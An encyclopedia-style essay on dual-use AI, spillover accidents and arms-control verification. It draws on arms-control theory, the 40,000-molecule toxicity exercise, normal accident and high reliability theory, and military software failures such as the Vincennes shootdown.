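# Dual-use risk and spillover accidents in the governance of transformative AI

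## What dual use, accident and spillover mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) has both civilian and military uses. A model that helps chemists look for medicines can also help them look for poisons, and the image recognition in a farmer's drone also works over a battlefield. States have governed other dual-use technologies, such as nuclear physics and microbiology, and have seen accidents with them hurt people who were not involved in running them. AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, treaties and company rules that steer how people build and use AI, has to deal with both problems together. Writers on the subject use several of its basic terms in more than one sense, and some of their disagreements are about what the terms mean.

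### Two senses of dual use

The narrower sense comes from arms control and export control. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of the European Union's regulation, defines dual-use items as items, including software and technology, that have both civil and military purposes. Exporters need a permit to send anything on the regulation's list out of the Union, and the list covers computers and telecommunications as well as nuclear equipment. In *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026) looked at the history of the phrase, and the earliest use they found was in a 1993 report on weapons of mass destruction by the US Office of Technology Assessment. That report seems to have been written on the assumption that readers already knew the idea.

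In the wider sense, a technology is dual-use if people can use it for both good and harm. *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (Forge, 2009) describes the general idea as a main purpose that is good, or at least not bad, and a bad secondary use that the developers did not intend. American biosecurity policy uses a version of this idea. According to *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*, a federal advisory board defined "dual-use research of concern" as life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, the environment or national security.

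Ammonium nitrate shows how the two senses of dual-use differ. Farmers use it as fertiliser and bomb-makers use it in improvised explosives, so it is dual-use in the wide sense even when no army is involved. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens describe the reverse case, a brain scanner that checks soldiers for blast damage, which is clearly a military use but very hard to call a harmful one. They conclude that the dual-use label can describe a technology but cannot be used to decide whether a given use of it is right.

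AI fits both senses. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) opens its taxonomy of ways to govern such technologies with the case of a small drug company in North Carolina whose researchers used an AI system to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

Each sense has its critics. Forge worries that the wide sense covers almost everything, since almost any object has some conceivable bad use. Forge would therefore call an item dual-use only if there is a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will build it into an improvised one. Whether an item is dual-use would then depend on time and place. Forge's example is scissors, which are dual-use from the airport security screen until the exit from baggage claim.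 *The limits of dual use*, an article on neuroscience research, criticises the civilian-military sense because the line between those domains has blurred. It recommends that regulators identify specific undesirable uses in politics, security, intelligence and war. This criticism is fair for AI too. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) reports that armies have flown drones made by DJI on a massive scale in Ukraine, although the company publicly opposes any weaponisation of its products.

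Still, the narrow sense is practical because people can apply it without first agreeing on what is good. From here on, "dual-use" by itself describes a technology with both civilian and military uses. Such technologies differ in distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and in integration, or how deeply they are embedded in both the armed forces and the civilian economy.

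### Transformative and frontier AI

Transformative AI is AI that greatly changes society. The term caught on because AI might have extreme and lasting effects without matching human thinking in every area. Authors disagree about how large the change must be. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, found that some used the term for change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others for something more drastic.

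Emery-Xu and colleagues call a technology transformative if it could rapidly and irreversibly change even one existing social or economic domain. They sort such technologies by the depth and breadth of the change. Nuclear weapons changed warfare deeply but little else, while early information technology changed most of the economy only mildly. They expect the change from advanced AI to be both deep and broad.

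Other definitions of transformative AI are stricter. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, requires a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, require AI to raise the growth of total factor productivity, roughly the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, to at least three to five times its historical average. In a country where that productivity has grown by 1% a year, it would have to grow by at least 3% to 5%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further and requires machines that, unaided, do every economically valuable task better than humans.

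These thresholds differ enough to cause confusion. Emery-Xu and colleagues use "transformative" partly for advances that fall short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts transformative AI somewhat above AGI. The lower threshold is more useful for questions about accidents, since an AI system can do outsiders a lot of harm well before it triples productivity growth. Below, "transformative AI" has this broader meaning unless an author's stricter definition matters.

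Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model leaves the category when better ones overtake it. The term describes how capable a model is relative to others, not what effects it has. An older, cheaper model that is widely used might transform an industry that the newest model has barely changed.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Emery-Xu et al. and Boulanin et al. both divide the risks of AI into three kinds, following Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Accident risk is the risk of unintended harm, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misuse risk is the risk of intentional harm, as when someone fakes a recording of a politician. Analysts were already using these two categories in 2019, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both focus attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the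 tool or the system that failed. This focus, they argued, leads to remedies that act on that step, such as ethics guidelines for engineers and punishment for culprits.

They added structural risk, which comes from the way a technology changes people's incentives or surroundings. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Because timetables interlocked, a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped to turn a crisis full of defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, so whatever harm they did fits neither older category. Similarly, if AI let one state track another's missile submarines, the submarines' owner might feel pressed to strike early in a crisis, and a nuclear war could follow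 without any AI system failing or even taking part.

Misuse, accidents and structural risks can be distinguished by whose behaviour would have to change to prevent harm. For misuse it is the malicious person's, and for an accident the engineer's. A structural risk stays about the same after any one person reforms, because somebody else in the same position will face the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope got so steep than which skier set it off.

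The categories overlap, as in the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which commentators had first blamed, detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats the crash as partly an accident and partly the product of bad incentives. It argues that any risk can be viewed from a structural perspective, so it makes little sense to ask what share of all risk is "structural".

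A commenter on that post disliked calling the crash an accident, since the engineers must have realised that they were making the car less safe. The same discussion produced a finer scale, taken from the law. In descending order, its levels are intent, harm that is a known side effect, recklessness (people know there is a chance of harm), negligence (they should have known), and accident in the strict sense, which covers only harm that nobody had reason to expect. Everyday speech uses "accident" more loosely. In the comments on another post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. From here on, "accident" has that looser meaning. It includes recklessness and negligence, but not harm that the people responsible knew would follow, and calling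 something an accident does not excuse anyone.

### From externality to spillover accident

An externality is a harm to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. For example, a tannery that empties its vats into a river saves money on waste disposal but pollutes the water of the village downstream.

The same logic applies when the harm is only a chance of disaster. Suppose a company would earn $10 million by releasing a product early, with a 1% risk of an accident that does $2 billion of damage, of which the company would have to pay for $100 million. The company's expected loss is 1% of $100 million, or $1 million, so the release looks profitable. The expected loss to everyone, including the company, is $20 million, twice what the company would earn.

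A spillover accident is an unintended event that harms people outside the organisation, sector or country that ran the activity. It is both an accident and an externality. Many harms are only one of the two, such as a tannery owner knowingly polluting a river, which is an externality, or a robot wrecking only its owner's warehouse, which is an accident.

The word "event" in the working definition excludes some harms that others count as accidents. Boulanin and colleagues give the internal combustion engine as an example of accidental harm, because it worked as it should and its emissions warmed the planet as a side effect. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* uses the effect of fossil fuels on the climate to show what the accident category misses. Under the working definition, global warming is an enormous externality but not a spillover accident, because it has built up from countless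 ordinary journeys and people have known about it for decades.

### The two boundaries

Once harm has left the organisation that caused it, it may also cross the boundary between military and civilian life or the one between countries. The two boundaries call for different remedies. Within a country, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out, legislatures, agencies and courts can set rules and liabilities that everyone has to accept, even if grudgingly. No such authority exists between countries. A harm can cross either boundary, both or neither, and the grid gives an invented example of each case.

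| | Harm stays in the country | Harm crosses a border |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm stays within the military or the civilian sector** | A retailer's AI agent wipes the order records of a supplier in the next town. | A power company's forecasting model fails and blacks out homes in the neighbouring country. |
| **Harm crosses between the sectors** | An army tests an AI jamming system and grounds flights at a civilian airport nearby. | A navy's cyber-defence agent mistakes a foreign port's computers for an attacker and shuts them down. |

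All four are spillover accidents. The retailer's accident counts because the supplier had no part in running the agent. Harm can also spread from the civilian sector to the military. For example, a faulty update from a commercial software firm could ground an air force's transport planes.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a state writes malicious software that disables an enemy's ministries, then copies itself onto hospital computers in a dozen other countries. The best-known real case is NotPetya, malware that struck Ukraine in 2017 and spread around the world. The state meant to damage the ministries, so that damage is not an accident. The damage to the hospitals is a spillover accident if the programmers did not mean the software to spread that far. This is true even if they were reckless and knew that it might, but not if they knew that it would. Outsiders will rarely have good evidence of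 what the programmers knew, so any classification of a real attack may have to stay provisional.

Suppose an intelligence agency builds a tool for breaking into computers, a thief copies it, and a criminal gang uses the copy to lock up a city's files for ransom. The thief and the gang both acted deliberately, so the attack on the city is misuse, even if the agency was careless. The agency's loss of the tool is an accident, because nobody there intended it and it led to harm to people outside the agency. If the attack then spreads to cities the gang didn't target, the extra damage is a second accident, caused by the gang.

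The gang's free choice to do harm does not affect whether the loss meets the definition, which depends only on whether the event was unintended and whether its harm spilled over. That choice may well mean that the agency should not be blamed or made to pay. The loss still matters, partly because it may be impossible to reverse. Forge notes that failing to control the supply of a physical thing on one occasion is not a failure for all time, whereas knowledge of how to make a weapon cannot be taken back once it is out. Software is closer to knowledge here because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues say, it is easy to copy, share and steal. After a single loss, other gangs can go on using copies of the agency's tool long after the police have caught this one.

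## How far civilian and military AI can be told apart

States have negotiated limits on long-range missiles and nuclear programmes but have failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons or modern drones, although all of these have closely related civilian technologies. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace much of the difference to information. A state that signs a limit wants to see enough of its rival to catch cheating without revealing its own military weaknesses in return. How easily military uses can be distinguished from civilian ones affects how much each side needs to see, and how deeply the technology is integrated into military and civilian activities affects how much each side reveals under inspection.

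### Detection and disclosure

An agreement needs more monitoring when civilian and military versions of a technology are hard to tell apart. Suppose two states agree to ban armed drones but keep civilian ones. If the two types look different from above, each state can check on the other with its own satellites. If they look alike, each needs more spies, or inspectors inside the other's factories.

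Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four things: the technology's physical features, whether its military and civilian versions share a development process, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert one version into the other. Warships are easy to tell from merchant ships because they carry large guns and heavy armour, and shipyards build them differently. Military and civilian biotechnology are hard to tell apart, partly because some lethal agents are microscopic.

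Allied inspectors struggled to tell civilian from military production in Germany after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles restricted arms production, and many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. The inspectors had orders to separate general-purpose machines from those intended for war, but many machines were both. The firm Rheinmetall produced artillery under the guise of railway development. The inspectors resorted to repeated surprise visits, which Germany had to accept because it had lost the war.

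A state that has not lost a war can refuse inspections, and how deeply a technology is integrated into the civilian and military sectors helps explain when it will. Vaynman and Volpe measure integration by how many uses the technology has in each sector and how much it costs to adopt. An inspector in a nuclear plant learns about the nuclear programme but very little about the country's tanks, while an inspector in a civilian drone factory might learn trade secrets about power systems, how many military drones the country could build in a war, and which buildings to bomb to stop production.

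Agreement is hardest when a technology is highly integrated and its civilian and military uses are difficult to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". In these cases, inspections have to be intrusive, which makes them too risky for states to accept.

| Military and civilian versions | Range of uses | Main obstacle | Example | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
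| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Neither is severe | Intercontinental missiles since 1970 | Numerical limits, at first without on-site inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Detecting cheating | Production of nuclear material | A ban on new nuclear-armed states, with inspectors inside civilian plants |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Exposing secrets | Warships between the world wars | Limits on tonnage, which each navy checked through its own intelligence |
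| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Both | Anti-satellite weapons since 1970 | Nothing, after three rounds of talks |

### What the dataset shows

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform since about 1760. They compared existing lists of military and economic technologies, then checked the result against the text of every arms-control agreement from 1816 to 2010. This gave them 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some changed character over time or came in distinct types. They used a codebook to score each episode as high or low on distinguishability and integration, and searched the record of negotiations in each for signs that detection or disclosure had been a problem.

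Five episodes fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only major agreement among them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. By contrast, states reached agreements in both of the episodes where the theory predicts agreement is easiest, and in many of the sixteen where the technology was widely used but its military and civilian versions were easy to tell apart.

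The numbers are small, and the same research team scored the technologies and interpreted the negotiations. Technologies that changed category are better evidence. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space launches used the same boosters and sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked for inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

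Civilian and military space technology became harder to tell apart over time. American intelligence had little trouble identifying early Soviet satellites, but by the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Bad relations partly explain this, but the last round ran from 1987 to 1989, when the United States and the Soviet Union had just accepted highly intrusive inspections of their medium-range missiles.

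AI is not in the dataset because the inclusion rules leave out components, enabling technologies and means of production. Vaynman and Volpe roughly scored a dozen excluded technologies, and rated both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They warn against inferring much from the lack of treaties on these technologies, since states had little to gain from mutual restraint and hardly tried. The same warning applies to AI, but they still conclude that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". They base this forecast on their theory and treat AI as a single technology.

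### Chips and data centres

How far civilian and military AI can be told apart depends on the component. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), where GPT stands for general-purpose technology, compares the components of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, rated distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for training data, low to medium for computing power, medium for software systems and high for hardware systems.

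A large data centre is easy to find. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a training cluster as an industrial installation with thousands of advanced chips, which needs power and cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain. A cluster's purpose is much harder to establish, because the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

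Hardware gives some clues about whether AI is for civilian or military use. Hickey points out that battlefield equipment needs to be durable and reliable more than fast, and will probably use older types of chip. But weapons research and the analysis of surveillance data can run on the same chips as a civilian laboratory's work. Individual chips also reveal little about their purpose. According to CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief on AI and computing hardware, several American universities announced that they held between 100 and 300 of the most sought-after AI chips for academic research. A far larger concentration of chips shows that somebody may be able to train a frontier model, but not who will use the model.

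Integration is high as well. Daley writes that a monitor checking the size of a training run might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of how the chips connect. The monitor could also use this information to work out how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

So a rule that allowed civilian training and banned military training would put data centres in the dead zone. Daley considers a different rule, under which states would declare every training run above a certain size, whoever ordered it. Inspectors would then not need to tell civilian from military work, but they would still see secrets, so this rule solves only half of the problem.

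### Model weights

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine what it does, have almost none of the features that make a warship or a missile silo recognisable. They fit in relatively small files that people can move or steal without being easily detected, and the broad training that produces a civilian model is equally useful for a military one.

Converting a civilian model to military use is also cheap. Developers can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of specialised data. Hickey gives the example of a model that has learned to recognise objects in general and, after fine-tuning on satellite and sensor data, can pick out the movements of an adversary's missiles. An inspector could learn more about the owner's intentions from the fine-tuning data than from the vast general dataset, but armies are especially reluctant to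 show reconnaissance images to rivals.

Hickey expects civilian and military AI to become harder to tell apart as models become more general. Long-term planning, for example, is as useful to a business as to a military. A general model's abilities are also harder to predict than a missile's range, because its developer may not know what it can do in a given field until someone tests it. The dead zone looks deepest for these models, since the same weights can serve a large part of the economy.

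Specialisation could make weights easier to tell apart. Hickey noted that in 2024 military drones used different models from those of the leading AI companies, because a drone has to navigate physical space and cannot wait for an answer from a distant data centre. If armed forces kept using such narrow models, an observer with access could recognise them. Such specialisation seems much less likely in planning, engineering and scientific research, where both sectors want general ability.

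### Finished applications

Hardware can make a finished system's purpose easier to judge. The American Aegis missile-defence system can intercept short- and medium-range missiles but does poorly against longer-range ones. Hickey reports that Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009 because it would have done little against Russian missiles and was plainly meant to stop Iranian ones. A general model that can predict the path of a medium-range missile may be able to do the same for a longer-range one, so the software is weaker evidence of intentions. Intercepting longer-range missiles would still require different interceptors, and building them is slow and visible.

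Hickey's high rating for hardware holds for purpose-built weapons but not for all drones. Vaynman and Volpe score drones since 2006 as hard to distinguish, and the DJI drones used in the war in Ukraine are the same models that farmers and photographers buy. Applications without special hardware are no easier to distinguish. A program that plans deliveries for a retailer can also plan them for an army, and a language model that handles customer enquiries can process intelligence reports. Whether such an application is military depends on its user, so an outsider has to find out who the user is.

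### How risk crosses between the sectors

Civilian AI progress adds to military capability most directly when armed forces adopt a civilian model. Hickey describes the strength of this effect as a conversion rate. If a 10% improvement in civilian capability brings a 2% improvement in military capability, the rate is 0.2. As the rate approaches 1, a rival has to treat every commercial advance as a military one. In July 2024, Hickey thought the rate was low because models were not yet reliable enough for many military settings and armed forces would have to test them and retrain staff. Hickey expected the rate to rise as those obstacles shrank, and companies were already testing systems for battlefield assessment and planning. Armed forces can adopt a model without its developer's consent, especially if the developer has published the weights.

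Research can also cross from civilian to military use. Fritz Haber found a way to synthesise ammonia, which is still essential to fertiliser production, and later drove the use of chlorine and phosgene as weapons in the First World War. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) uses his career to introduce the problem for the life sciences. Export controls at a border could not have stopped Haber from applying his expertise to weapons.

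Military demand and military products also affect the civilian sector. The chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor once received up to 95% of its revenue from the armed forces or NASA, according to Hickey, whereas the leading AI developers of 2024 earned theirs mostly from civilian customers. A company that depends on one large military buyer has reason to design for that buyer. Civilian use of military products can be harmless, as when NASA built cheap research rockets from the motors of retired anti-aircraft missiles. But shared use also exposes civilians to attack. Vaynman and Volpe note that an adversary could use what it learns about civilian factories to destroy those capable of military production. If an army and a hospital rent space in the same data centre, the hospital shares the risk of an attack on the army, which is an externality even if the attack is deliberate.

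Civilian AI can disturb international peace without any army adopting it. Boulanin and colleagues consulted more than 200 experts for their 2025 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which maps such risks by cause, type of AI, area of life and how well established they are. Two of the report's cases of misuse have little to do with armies. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a faked recording appeared in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud. The candidate lost, but it is still disputed whether the recording decided the result. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude for extortion, including to choose which data to steal and how much ransom to demand.

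The accidents that worry Boulanin and colleagues include chatbot errors that accumulate online and erode trust in official information. A government might then struggle to calm its public after a cyberattack of uncertain origin. The structural risks they identify include mass unemployment, dependence on AI for judgement, and conflict over the minerals and water that the industry needs. They also warn that publishing advanced models could help hostile forces, while withholding them could push states that feel left behind towards other threats.

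The SIPRI team also asked a small group of invited experts to rate their concern about misuse from 0 to 5. Fourteen of 15 gave the top rating to political uses such as deception and surveillance, and nine of 15 gave it to cyberattacks. Only one of 14 gave it to physical attacks, though nine others chose 4. The poll was small and measured the experts' concern, not how often the harms occur. Boulanin and colleagues found that the answers depended on profession. AI researchers tended to stress what was new, while specialists in a particular field compared AI with earlier technology. On biological weapons, for instance, AI researchers worried that models would spread the necessary knowledge, and biosecurity experts replied that an attacker also needs money, skill and the intention to attack.

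### The 40,000 molecules

The search for toxic molecules at the North Carolina drug company is a hard case because so little separated civilian from military use. The company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, had been invited to speak about misuse at Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference on scientific advances that might affect the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. Its researchers already had a program that proposed new drug molecules and scored them higher for a useful biological effect and lower for predicted toxicity. For the exercise, they rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. The resulting candidates included VX, other known chemical-warfare agents, and new structures with a higher predicted toxicity than VX.

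None of the four signs of a military programme would have helped an observer here. The exercise used the company's ordinary software and server and publicly available data, and the conversion took hours. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that the exercise resembled the company's day-to-day work. Even the people involved had not seen the danger until they received the invitation. This fits what smaller firms told Boulanin and colleagues, that dual use was rarely a priority for them.

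The exercise proved much less about weapons. The researchers made none of the molecules and did not assess whether anyone could. The new structures were also unlike the pesticides, pollutants and drugs that made up most of the toxicity model's data, so the scores were extrapolations. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, rightly states that the exercise showed how easily people can redirect such a program, not that the particular molecules are toxic. A list of structures also does not solve the problems of producing, storing and delivering a usable weapon.

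Brackmann and colleagues, one of whom had co-written the published account of the exercise, called it a wake-up call. But they noted that chemists already know how to make the traditional agents, so an attacker would find those easier than an untested invention. They also noted that a new poison would still fall under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers any toxic chemical used as a weapon, whether or not it is on the treaty's lists.

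The Chemical Weapons Convention also suggests that control may be possible even when nobody can observe the design stage. Vaynman and Volpe classify chemical technology as hard to separate into civilian and military uses, but with only a narrow role in armed forces, and states accepted inspections. By 2022 inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 99% of declared stockpiles. Chemical weapons are probably a relatively favourable case, because the stockpiles and the equipment for making them are physical, while an AI-assisted cyberattack might never pass through a comparable stage.

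### If almost everything is dual-use

Forge objects that the wide sense of "dual-use" covers nearly every object. The same objection applies to the narrow sense, since armies use lorries, tinned food and spreadsheets. Vaynman and Volpe accept that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, and say that every modern arms-control agreement has limited something with a civilian use. A yes-or-no label therefore gives a regulator almost no information. Armoured vehicles and nuclear technology are both dual-use, but inspectors can count armoured vehicles in agreed zones, whereas they have to go inside a nuclear plant to learn what it is for.

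Boulanin and colleagues answer the objection differently. They concede that people can use machetes and cars for violence, and note that Toyota pick-up trucks became ISIS's favourite vehicles. They argue that AI differs because it lowers the skill needed for some sophisticated attacks, lets attackers work on a much larger scale and might create new ways to do harm. The extortion case supports the first two points fairly well. Their example for the third, the toxic-molecule exercise, is weak support because nobody knows whether the new molecules would work.

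Distinguishability and integration are worth measuring for AI because the results differ between systems. Model weights generally do badly on both measures, but a purpose-built interceptor does not. A data centre falls in between, because inspectors can find it and estimate its size even if its purpose stays hidden. The difficulty of telling civilian from military AI is a reason against rules that name AI or its components without specifying an amount or a use. According to CFG, no widely accepted multilateral control list explicitly named advanced AI models as dual-use in 2024, although several covered software for developing weapons. Adding every advanced AI chip to such a list would bring in university clusters without showing who was building a weapon.

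## Why complex systems have accidents, and what military buying adds

An army that adopts a commercial AI model connects it to sensors, weapons and crews that the developer may never have seen. Researchers studied accidents in complex systems like this long before modern AI, mainly in power plants, aircraft and warships, and they disagree about whether a well-run organisation can prevent them. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the way a military orders and tests software, years before using it, can make an accident more likely.

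### Complexity and coupling

In 1979 over half of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory that grew out of this case, traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. The whole core might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours in.

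The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), concluded that some systems will have accidents however hard people try to avoid them. His theory has two variables, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity is the extent to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. It tends to be high where parts share a supply, feed back into each other or can only be measured indirectly. Tight coupling means there is little slack. Steps cannot wait, their order cannot change, and only one method will reach the goal.

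A dam is tightly coupled but simple. If a part breaks, engineers understand what is happening even if they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because one dean can stand in for another and fixing most bad decisions can wait until next term. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow argues that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Every part of a system can fail, including its procedures and operators, and in a complex system some small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody anticipated. Designers cannot check every combination, since even 100 parts make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone has understood it. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it follows from the structure of the system, though it may be very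 rare. Most accidents have a simpler cause, the failure of a component, and could have been prevented.

Tight coupling and complexity also require opposite kinds of management. Tightly coupled systems need central control and complex ones need local control. Central control is needed because there is no time for discussion and only the people at the top can see the whole system, and local control because only the people beside the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Extra alarms and backups may not make a system safer, since they add parts that can interact. Perrow's theory therefore implies that society should redesign, cut back or abandon the most dangerous systems.

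Perrow's theory is hard to test. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that Perrow rated aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which he rated much lower, has always been dangerous. Perrow's partial answer is that miners mostly die in ordinary component failures, while his theory is about system accidents. A more serious problem, which Perrow admitted, is that his ratings may have come partly from a rough idea of how often each industry had system accidents, in which case the theory's fit with the record proves little.

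### The case for high reliability

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied that some organisations run hazardous technology for decades with very few accidents. They studied American aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among others, and attributed the safety record to how these organisations work. Karl Weick and colleagues later listed five habits of a "high reliability organisation". Its staff worry about small failures, distrust simple explanations, closely watch daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and defer to whoever knows most about the problem. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog post on the theory, adds continuous training and the rehearsal of imagined failures.

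Aircraft carriers seem to escape Perrow's dilemma about central and local control. The navy has a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. At least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, which stops landing aircraft, so one person's mistake need not be fatal.

Leveson and colleagues doubt that other organisations can copy this. The carrier studies took place in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather and lose little by it. The technology had changed slowly, and the crews knew almost everything about it. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers made it loosely coupled, with wide gaps between aircraft. A sailor can safely abort a landing because the sky around a carrier is usually empty. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from another runway.

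### Nuclear near-misses

The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a favourable case for high reliability theory, because preventing an accidental war had the highest priority, money was plentiful, and the people involved were disciplined and intensively trained. Sagan nevertheless found records of a series of close calls in formerly classified archives.

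Sagan described one false alarm to the Minnesota news site Racket for *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at a figure on the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. A wiring mistake set off the alarm for a Soviet attack at Volk Field in Wisconsin, and pilots there started their engines. Their commander telephoned Duluth to check, then drove onto the runway with lights flashing to stop them.

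Three days later, staff at a radar site detected a satellite near Cuba just as somebody ran a test tape that simulated an attack, and they reported incoming missiles. Ding recounts a similar false alarm in 1979, when training data entered the warning computers during a brief circuit failure and the United States took the first steps towards retaliation.

In *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract, Sagan gives three reasons for accidents in complex organisations. Backups often share a hidden weakness with the main device, so one cause disables both. Tight coupling spreads the failure. People also protect their own part of the organisation, which makes it harder to learn from accidents. According to *Accidents, Normal*, Sagan judged high reliability theory to be weaker than normal accident theory.

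That judgement is reasonable, but the near-misses don't settle the matter. As Leveson and colleagues note, one reader may take Sagan's stories as proof of luck and another as proof of robust defences. The commander at Volk Field distrusted the simple explanation and asked the people on the spot, as Weick would have wanted. The evidence about learning counts more heavily against high reliability theory, which depends on organisations learning from close calls, because this organisation had strong reasons to learn from them.

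### Flaws that come with the software

Ding thinks that both theories focus too much on how armed forces run a system after they receive it. One study of military aviation mishaps placed 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions earlier, in the concept stage. The criticism is a little unfair to Perrow, who did care about design, but Ding adds an account of how a military ends up with a bad design.

American military software has usually followed the waterfall model, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and users test it only after that, when changes are slow and expensive. Ding expects three consequences: confusing screens and controls, hazards that nobody discovers because the developers don't know how crews will behave, and known hazards that nobody fixes.

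The failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in the final days of the 1991 Gulf War had elements of the last two. A Patriot air-defence battery missed an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot's computer tracked targets less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew this and had written a patch, but they did not rush it out because they assumed crews would restart the computer often. Ding argues that no change in the Army's culture could have prevented the deaths. That seems too strong, since an army that paid more attention to small failures might have told the contractor how long its crews left the computers running.

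On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The display gave altitude without showing whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He recalled that the Navy spent one meeting of a few hours reviewing the specification.

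The best evidence in this case predates the disaster. Congress's General Accounting Office had finished its interviews by March 1988, so hindsight cannot have shaped what the interviewees said. Its report listed many limitations in the testing of Aegis, including that crews could guess where and when the mock attacks would come.

Perrow's theory also explains part of what happened. The computer may have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a Navy plane landing on a carrier, so when the crew asked about the old number, they got the wrong aircraft. Ding answers that designers should have foreseen this and added an alert. High reliability theorists can point to a tactical officer who was uncomfortable with computers and reportedly stuck paper notes on the screen. Still, the official investigation's 153-page report was lopsided, referring to the captain more than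 70 times and never mentioning RCA.

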